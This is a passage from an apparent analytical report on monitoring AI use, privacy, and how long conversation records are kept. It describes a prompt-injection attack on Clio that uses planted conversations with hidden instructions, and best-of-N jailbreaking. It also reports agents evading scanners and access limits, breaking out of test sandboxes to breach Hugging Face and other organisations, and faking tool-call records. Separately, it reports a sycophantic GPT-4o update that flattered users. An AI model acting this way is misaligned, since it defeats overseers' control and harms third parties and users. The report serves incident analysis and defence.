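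Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image generators for. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a non-private system. That result is encouraging for common topics, but evaluators who compare two summaries can't notice a rare topic that both omit. In Urania's own tests, it covered fewer topics than the non-private system. Its privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so a person who has many conversations gets weaker protection.

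Google's other system, described in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), is meant to show developers how people use AI features on phones and similar devices and where those features fail. A language model labels each input inside protected hardware (confidential computing), and only differentially private totals leave it. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, in June 2026 give an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per user for discovering labels.

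The slides also report that Google runs this on ordinary processors with a small model, Gemma 3 4B, in batches of up to about 100,000 inputs. A batch of that size has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one instance of a one-in-a-million failure. The technology suits broader questions, such as whether a translation model handles new slang poorly in some region, an example from Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*.

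### An attack on Clio

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions, so they relied on several layers of protection, each of which might catch what the others missed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an outsider could defeat all the layers together.

In one attack on Clio, the attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease that person mentioned to a chatbot. The attacker starts 49 conversations that mention the same details. Each contains hidden instructions to Clio's models: the first model should copy the text exactly, and the summarising model should include any medical history it finds in the group. If Clio requires at least 50 conversations in a group, it discards these 49 on their own. If the victim's conversation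 joins them, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description that names the disease. The threshold therefore helps the attacker, because the description appears only if the group includes the victim's conversation.

Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, with 1,000 WildChat conversations and 100 invented medical ones as targets. They attacked the targets one at a time and tried four families of models. An attacker guessing from the known details alone was right 22% of the time.

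| Models running Clio | Victim grouped with the copies | Attacker names a disease from the summary | Attacker right if it guesses in all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 65% | 71% |
| Gemma | 46% | 19% | 37% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 20% | 37% |
| Claude | 43% | 17% | 34% |

When the attacker named a disease from the summary, it was right every time with three of the model families and 98% of the time with Qwen. Claude was the most resistant, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. Using a language model to interpret the summaries raised the last figure for Claude from 34% to 39%.

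The attack is much less effective in a larger sample because the copies are less likely to be grouped with the victim. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of diseases extracted fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

The privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them its top score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and sex are common details. This result weakens the original privacy test, which relied on the same kind of auditor, because an auditor can be 98% accurate at spotting invented names and still miss a combination of ordinary facts that identifies someone.

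With Claude models, Urania did better than Clio even at weak privacy settings. At $\varepsilon=25$, 48% of the diseases the attacker named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio, because Urania's noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary. At $\varepsilon=50$ the figure was 65%, and with Qwen it was 100%. Annamalai and colleagues chose these values for comparison and say that real deployments typically don't use them. At $\varepsilon=25$ the mathematical limit gives no useful protection, since $e^{25}$ is about 72 billion.

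Anthropic acknowledged the risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, but questioned how feasible the attack was. Its later appendix, which doesn't name Cliopatra, says that planting conversations is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and get past human review.

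Sampling is probably the strongest of these defences. If the chat service sampled 250,000 of a week's 70 million conversations, it would include about one in 280. An attacker would need to plant nearly 14,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the victim's conversation would also have a one-in-280 chance of being included. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, it would succeed against a chosen person about once in 14,000 attempts. An operator that ran the tool on all its traffic would lose this defence.

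Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover their attack. They argue that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know enough about a study to plant conversations, and that abusers already send Claude very large numbers of messages.

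In response to the Imperial finding, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. This should make it harder to identify people from published groups, although an attacker could plant more copies. The higher minimum will also hide more of the rare behaviour that a safety researcher might be looking for.

### Measuring low rates with fixed labels

Clustering is a poor way to measure how often something happens. Anthropic says that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and recommends a classifier with fixed categories instead. Two companies have published low rates measured with such classifiers.

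In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in only about 0.01% of messages, so the rate was about seven times higher when counted by user than by message.

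OpenAI cautioned that small differences in method could change such low figures a great deal. False alarms can also distort them, just as they swamped the chat service's alerts. If the true rate were 0.02%, a classifier that caught every case but wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users would give a rate of 0.07%. An operator can correct for this if it knows the false-positive rate, but measuring a rate that low requires people to check many thousands of harmless examples.

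In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two universities published *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. A model judged this potential from the conversations alone, so the researchers could not tell what users went on to believe or do.

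Even the rarer of the two is about 170 times as common as a one-in-a-million failure, and would appear about 250 times in the sample. A one-in-a-million failure would appear once or twice, and a false-positive rate of just 0.01% would produce about 150 false alerts alongside it.

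## How documented failures were found

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have described several failures in enough detail to show who noticed them and which records helped. Two of the failures affected customers, one happened while OpenAI's staff were trying out a new model, and two happened during security tests.

### Three bugs in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model.

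The routing bug began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the bug worse, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. The character bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The compiler bug, in software that translates programs for a particular chip, sometimes excluded the most likely next token.

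Anthropic's internal privacy controls restricted when its engineers could open users' conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic says that the controls protect users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

Users noticed the problem first, but their early reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the routing bug began. It removed the character bug on 2 September and began deploying a fix for the routing bug two days later. The compiler bug lasted longest on an older model, Opus 3. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, after users reported problems with it.

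Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Staff saw complaints rising online but couldn't connect them to particular updates. The bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

The number of users was probably not the obstacle. Suppose that a bug affects 0.8% of the chat service's ten million daily conversations, and that one in 100 affected conversations leads to an additional complaint. Complaints would rise from 100,000 a day to 100,800. If complaints varied only by chance, the operator could reliably detect this increase with about 12 million conversations, just over a day's traffic. But the ordinary drift of 2,000 complaints assumed earlier would easily hide an increase of 800.

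Metadata alone could have revealed the routing bug if the logs had paired the length of each request with the type of server that answered it. Anthropic could evidently count misrouted requests once it knew of the bug, because it reports a rate below 0.0004% on Google's cloud platform. But a share of requests can understate how many people were affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

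Finding stray Thai characters requires the text, but a program can search it without anyone reading it, and Anthropic has added such a test to its release process. The compiler bug was harder to investigate because the same prompt could fail on one request and work on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the update there as a precaution.

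Anthropic says that specific reports from users helped it isolate the bugs. Those users had read outputs that its engineers could not. The company has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and to build tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

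Before the release, OpenAI had scores from its standard evaluations and results from an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries a new version. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model. OpenAI did not run an evaluation for sycophancy before the release.

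Expert testers who had spent time talking to the model were the first to notice something wrong. Some said it "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' ratings and began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also describes complaints from users.

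Totals are normally best at detecting a change across a large share of conversations, but they failed here because they measured the wrong thing. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the signals it trained the model on. It acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It then relied partly on the same kind of rating to decide whether the model was ready. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that the approval was a symptom of the problem.

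Conversation worked better because sycophancy was common enough for testers to encounter it in ordinary use. If the update had made one answer in a million dangerous, the same testers would almost certainly have missed those answers.

### Judging an agent's whole trajectory

The OpenAI model that disguised a credential to get past a scanner had also disobeyed instructions in another trial. Staff asked it to improve on a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around the limits on outside access and made the public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it in record-setting entries.

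OpenAI's earlier evaluations had not predicted the failures, which it found during what it calls limited, monitored internal use. The available records included the model's actions, its comments to users and its written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say whether an employee or a program noticed first, or give the dates needed to calculate how long detection took. It reports no totals, so readers can't tell whether counting blocked actions, for example, would have given an earlier warning.

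Reading the sequence of actions led OpenAI to change how it monitors such models. Many existing controls checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. The trajectory monitor instead looks across the sequence for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. When it pauses a session, it alerts the user, who decides whether to continue.

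Uploading code to a public site is ordinary for a programming agent, so a monitor can identify the GitHub submission as a violation only if it also has the earlier instruction to post on Slack.

Judging steps separately can also produce many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless 200-step tasks. A monitor that judges the whole task can use context to avoid some of these alarms, but if it rereads everything after each step, it processes 20,100 steps instead of 200. Engineers can reduce this processing by checking less often or reusing earlier work, although less frequent checks give an agent more time to act between checks.

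OpenAI's replay test of the new safeguards covered only incidents staff already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the monitor would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour. One missed action, which OpenAI rated low in severity, was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI published no false-alarm rate, though it says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

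OpenAI reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in employees' use of the model since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its staff found evidence that agents in its security tests, which the report did not cover, had broken into another company.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they set up a message board on an internal server, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’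 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI had full-content records of the agents' runs, including their reasoning. It also had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that these monitors did not run on the tests involved. Staff did receive other warnings, which OpenAI describes in its technical report:

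| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed a server failure caused by heavy agent traffic | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuilt the server; tests resumed on 7 July |
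| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests and investigated further |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed the warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI agrees that some should have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had detected it earlier that week, so within about five days of its start. The company relied on its own security data, not the agents' transcripts. SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, reports that the company used a language model to help sort the security signals and reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 entries.

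OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later concerned activity on OpenAI's systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore connected its agents to the breach nine days after the breach began, and about eight weeks after the first sighting of a message board.

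#### What the totals showed

The alerts that reached OpenAI's security staff came from metadata, such as network scans, server load and account activity. The metadata showed that something was wrong and which test was responsible, but not what the agents were trying to do. The response in June suggests that an alert is easier to dismiss when the agents' purpose is unknown.

OpenAI could also have narrowed its search by looking at which tasks its models had never solved. There were 198 of these among the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, and according to OpenAI they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with an apparently impossible task were much more likely to look for a way to cheat, and an operator could identify such tasks from test scores alone.

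#### What reading the records added

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The transcripts also showed agents joining the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. The researchers could not have learned either of these things from Hugging Face's security log.

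It was hard to find all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285 that contained terms linked to the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 from a search for the message board's location. To look for gaps, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the transcript that had produced it. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts were missing some activity, so the records covered slightly over 90% of what agents did on the board. Even if all 100 messages had been traced, up to about 3% of the relevant messages could still have been missing, at 95% confidence by the rule of three.

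Some records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made a tool call appear to run a different command from the one it ran. Investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out more successful tampering. This strengthens the argument for recording tool calls at a boundary the agent can't alter, as well as in the agent's own transcript.

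The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the work used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript. That cost may be reasonable after a serious breach, but it is far too high for routine monitoring.

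#### Would reading in real time have stopped it?

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour for its investigation. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a failure that nobody had seen before. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate.

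Staff would also have had to respond differently to an earlier alert than they did in June, when they allowed the test to continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company detected or investigated the breach. But Hugging Face's disclosure supports the claim that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself.

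### Anthropic's search of old test runs

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked its own records after a disclosure by OpenAI on 21 July. Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident happened in April and that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

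Anthropic had kept transcripts of the tests, but the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses for released models. It began reading the transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. Anthropic says it identified all three incidents by the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The April incident had therefore gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, although the search that found it took two days.

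Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the disclosure. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, Anthropic would have had to read about 39% of the runs, or 55,000.

Searching worked much better than sampling would have because Anthropic knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. But if Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30 days, those from the April incident would have been gone by the time it had a reason to look.

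### Comparing the routes to discovery

| Failure | Where it arose | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude bugs | Customer use | Complaints from users | About three weeks until Anthropic investigated |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Customer use | Testers had doubts; feedback after release made the problem clear | Three days from the start of release |
| Long-running OpenAI model | Internal use | Monitored trial; first observer not stated | Not stated |
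| Hugging Face breach | Security test | Hugging Face's live monitoring; OpenAI made the link after its own alert | Up to five days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
| Claude's access to three organisations | Security test | Search of stored transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incident |

None of these accounts describes a program that reads full conversations finding a failure first. This isn't strong evidence against such programs, because the company had left its usual monitors off in both security-test cases. The account of the long-running model also doesn't rule out that a program detected the failure first.

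The three agent cases show how useful full-content records can be once an investigation begins, but companies can't always keep such records for customers. Security tests don't involve customers' private conversations, so OpenAI could let outside investigators read transcripts with the models' full reasoning. Anthropic's engineers couldn't freely open customers' conversations to diagnose a bug, and under a ZDR arrangement those conversations might not be stored at all.

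Failure rates from the tests don't apply to customers' use. In ExploitGym, a model tries to attack software, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure what its models could do. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure dropped by more than a factor of 100 in some cases.

### The failures nobody found

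A list of documented failures can include only those that someone noticed and a company chose to disclose. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious. Even a complete log of known incidents would omit those nobody has recognised. Anthropic's three incidents would probably have gone unrecognised for longer if Hugging Face had not detected its attackers and OpenAI had not disclosed its role.

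The delays are biased in the same way. Suppose that 100 failures begin on the same day, and 50 take a month to notice while the other 50 take two years. A researcher who collects the known cases after one year will find only the first 50, with an average delay of one month. The delays in the table are therefore weak evidence of how long a typical failure lasts.

The published cases also involve failures far more common than one in a million. The routing bug affected 8,000 requests per million when it began, and even the rarest case, Anthropic's six test runs, was about 43 per million. Users reported the problem with the GPT-4o update within days, but they may not report a rare dangerous answer that quickly, especially if the person who received it wanted it.

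None of the companies compared two ways of logging the same traffic. Freer access to conversations might have helped Anthropic fix its bugs sooner, but the company also blamed unreliable evaluations and its failure to connect complaints with updates, and it didn't estimate how much each problem delayed the fixes. Anthropic could compare logging methods on the 141,006 test runs it has already searched. It could give one team the full transcripts and another only the metadata, without telling either team which six runs were affected. For customer traffic, an operator could plant artificial failures and measure how many each method detected, how long it took and how many real conversations staff had to open.

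## How long records are kept

Anthropic could search in July for a break-in that had happened in April because it still had the transcripts. Keeping an ordinary chat service's text for three months costs very little. Agents produce far more data, and the cost of keeping it depends heavily on how the operator stores it.

### Storage volume

Suppose that three services each handle ten million interactions a day, and that their records have the following sizes:

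| Record | Assumed size | One day | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-server log line | 250 bytes | 2.5 GB | 75 GB | 225 GB | 0.9 TB |
| Chat | 8 KB | 80 GB | 2.4 TB | 7.2 TB | 29 TB |
| Agent trajectory | 4 MB | 40 TB | 1,200 TB | 3,600 TB | 14,600 TB |

At about four bytes per token, an 8 KB chat contains 2,000 tokens. The agent's 4 MB could consist of a 200,000-token transcript (0.8 MB) and 3.2 MB of files and screenshots.

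If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month (another assumption), the operator pays $48 a month to hold 30 days of chats and about $580 to hold a year of them. It therefore has almost no financial reason to delete chats. Having a model read all the chats, as Clio does, would cost about $4,900 a day at 2024 prices. The agent service would pay $24,000 a month to hold 30 days of trajectories and $292,000 to hold a year of them. Backup copies and search indexes can multiply these storage costs.

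### Deduplication, compression and tiers

A model doesn't remember its earlier calls, so an agent's software usually sends it the whole task so far at every step. An operator that saves each prompt in full therefore saves the first message again at every later step. If a task has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript contains 200,000 tokens, but the saved prompts contain

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 2{,}000 \times 5{,}050 = 10.1 \text{ million tokens.}$$

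That is about 40 MB of text instead of 0.8 MB. A task with 200 steps would take up about 160 MB, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Deduplication avoids this waste. The software computes a short fingerprint of each message, stores the message once under that fingerprint, and saves only a list of fingerprints for each step. An investigator can use the list to rebuild any prompt exactly. This matters because some agents shorten their history partway through a task. Anthropic, for example, offers developers features that clear old tool results or condense the earlier conversation. Without the list, an investigator might assume that the model still had the full history and blame it for ignoring an instruction that the software had already removed.

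Deduplication makes deletion harder. If two customers' records point to the same stored message, the operator can erase it only when neither record needs it. Customers who encrypt their records with separate keys avoid this problem, but identical messages then become different encrypted data, so the operator has to store both.

Compression replaces repeated strings within a file with short references, and might shrink ordinary text to a third of its size. It isn't a reliable substitute for deduplication, because the common gzip format only finds repeats within the previous 32 KB, and the prompt in this example is longer than that after four steps. Compression also does little for screenshots, since image formats usually compress them already.

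Tiered storage keeps recent records on fast disks and moves older ones to cheaper storage that takes longer to search. If the slow tier costs $2 per terabyte a month, storing a year of trajectories costs about $51,000 a month with only the latest 30 days on fast disks, compared with $292,000 with the whole year on them. An operator can also discard part of the record as it ages, for instance by deleting the text after 30 days and keeping the classifier scores for longer. Only the second approach reduces how much of users' writing the operator holds.

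### How much detection a longer period buys

An operator can't investigate a failure properly if it deleted the record before anyone noticed. Suppose that the delay between a failure and its discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $\mu$ days. This means that an undiscovered failure has the same chance of coming to light each day, however old it is. With a retention period of $R$ days, the chance that the record still exists when someone discovers the failure is

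$$1 - e^{-R/\mu}.$$

For a mean delay of 30 days, the chat service would get the following results:

| Retention period | Share of failures with a surviving record | Conversations stored |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 70 million |
| 30 days | 63% | 300 million |
| 60 days | 86% | 600 million |
| 90 days | 95% | 900 million |
| 180 days | 99.8% | 1.8 billion |

Keeping records for 90 days instead of 30 triples the stored content and covers another 32% of failures. Doubling the period to 180 days covers less than 5% more.

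The operator could in principle calculate the best period. If a surviving record is worth $V$ per failure, and each day of retention costs $c$ per failure, including the cost to privacy, then the benefit minus the cost is greatest at

$$R^* = \mu \ln\!\left(\frac{V}{c\mu}\right).$$

Nobody has a good way to quantify the loss of privacy, but in the formula the best retention period depends little on $V$, the value of a record. Doubling $V$ lengthens the period by only 21 days. The mean delay matters more. If it were 90 days instead of 30, a 30-day limit would cover 28% of failures and a 90-day limit would cover 63%.

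In the model, each failure is a single event in the past. If the chat service is still giving ten dangerous answers a day when someone notices the first, staff can study new cases even if they have deleted the old ones. They would need the old records mainly to find out when the problem began and whom it affected. A one-time breach produces no new examples, so its records are much harder to replace.

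### Slow failures and slow campaigns

Some failures can take far longer to discover than the average delay suggests. Suppose that 90% of failures have a mean delay of 5 days and the remaining 10% have a mean of 255 days. The overall mean is 30 days, but a 30-day limit covers 91% of failures and a 90-day limit covers 93%. An operator looking only at these totals would see little reason to keep records longer. But among the slow failures, the 90-day limit raises coverage from 11% to 30%, and these may be the failures that the operator's other monitoring is worst at finding.

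A gap in Anthropic's classifiers went undiscovered for much longer than 30 days. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that analyses the company's report, the people who rate Claude's answers for outside vendors used it from May 2025 to April 2026 without classifiers to block dangerous biological content. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags. Anthropic's February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", in a phrase quoted by The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

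Anthropic could check what had happened because it still had the transcripts. It ran a new classifier over them, which flagged 62 transcripts outside of deliberate red teaming, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, and use had been steady, about 9% of the exchanges from those eleven months would have remained. Storing only classifier labels would not have helped, because none existed for that period.

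Diminishing returns also don't apply when a reviewer needs several records together. The requests for the letter from a bank and the telephone script came 42 days apart. If discovery takes another 30 days on average after the last request, the chance of still having the letter is zero for any retention period up to 42 days. Extending retention from 30 to 90 days triples the stored content and raises that chance from zero to about 80%.

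An attacker who reads in a published policy that records are kept for 30 days can wait 31 days between steps, so that the logs never hold records of two steps at once. But these waits would stretch a ten-step attack to at least 279 days, and the attacker might lose access to a stolen account in the meantime.

### Detecting misuse across sessions

One reason to keep records is that some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

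Suppose a service has ten million accounts, and one in 1,000 asks each of these two questions in a given month. An alert on either question would flag about 20,000 accounts. If people asked the questions independently, only about ten accounts would ask both by chance, few enough for staff to review. But security professionals ask both as part of their work. If a tenth of the people who ask the first question also ask the second, an alert that requires both would flag 1,000 accounts. That is far fewer than 20,000, but most would still belong to innocent people.

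Another example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Checking the requests together makes the repetition obvious, so a classifier doesn't have to judge each of the 300 correctly on its own.

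Stolen credentials create a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) says that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually. The operator has to know the account's normal traffic to recognise the theft. The blog post on Anthropic's risk report says the company has seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

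Some of this detection doesn't require stored text. The operator could label each request when it arrives, delete the text and keep the label with an account identifier. Two labels would be enough to connect the question about software weaknesses with the one about remote access. A count of refusals would reveal many best-of-N attacks, and times and network addresses might reveal a stolen key. But reviewers would need the text to tell an authorised security test from an attack, and to search for a pattern that nobody had thought to label.

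### The 2026 dispute over 30 days

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Only approved partners could use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was a general release of the same underlying model with more safeguards. The rule mainly affected businesses that had zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations. Other Claude models kept their existing terms.

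Anthropic argued that some attacks, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, state espionage and data extortion, become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee could read the retained conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic would delete all other conversations after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them.

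*Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of the original announcement, includes endorsements of the rule from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Anthropic chose to publish these statements, so they show little about how customers reacted in general.

Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within days, while its lawyers reviewed the policy, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes a concern about competition as well as privacy, since investigators at Anthropic, a rival company, might see Microsoft's or its customers' data if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize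 Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, since thirty days of storage could have exposed the puzzles.

Customers also could not easily tell who would hold their data. Anthropic said that if they used Fable 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service, the retained data would stay within Amazon's cloud. Yet according to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, these customers had to turn on a setting called "provider data sharing".

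In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Axios quoted these passages a week later, when OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect such attacks while preserving ZDR.

Anthropic changed its position on 1 September. It announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that businesses would be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, under ZDR until the new system was ready. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers. Many accepted the security argument but objected to giving another company custody of the data, because they would have to notify their own customers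 and change contracts. Customers bound by rules on who could read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports wanted their own trained staff to read flagged conversations. Stripe, whose security chief had endorsed the June rule, welcomed the chance to keep the logs in its own environment.

Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that when Anthropic released an early version of the new system on 23 November, it still required customers to keep prompts and responses for 30 days. Customers could now hold these records themselves and keep the encryption keys. Headlines described this as the end of the retention requirement, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, also attributed the change to pressure from businesses.

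By late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the rule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November. The default retention period was now "at least 30 days". Zero data retention (ZDR) required Anthropic's express authorisation, and temporary ZDR covered only eligible customers' internal business applications. An organisation with ZDR could turn on retention for a single workspace and keep ZDR in the others. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic had not imposed the requirement on its latest Opus model.

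### Evidence for 30 days in particular

Anthropic argues that it has to store data for "a meaningful period of time". As Help Net Security observed in September, this doesn't show that the period should be 30 days. Anthropic also hadn't said how much of the stored traffic its monitoring examines at once. If it examines seven days at a time, the other 23 days don't help it connect requests automatically.

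How long records need to be kept depends on the kind of misuse. An attacker using best-of-N jailbreaking can send hundreds of requests within an hour, so keeping records for a day would usually be enough to catch the attack. Espionage can last for months, so 30 days might be too short.

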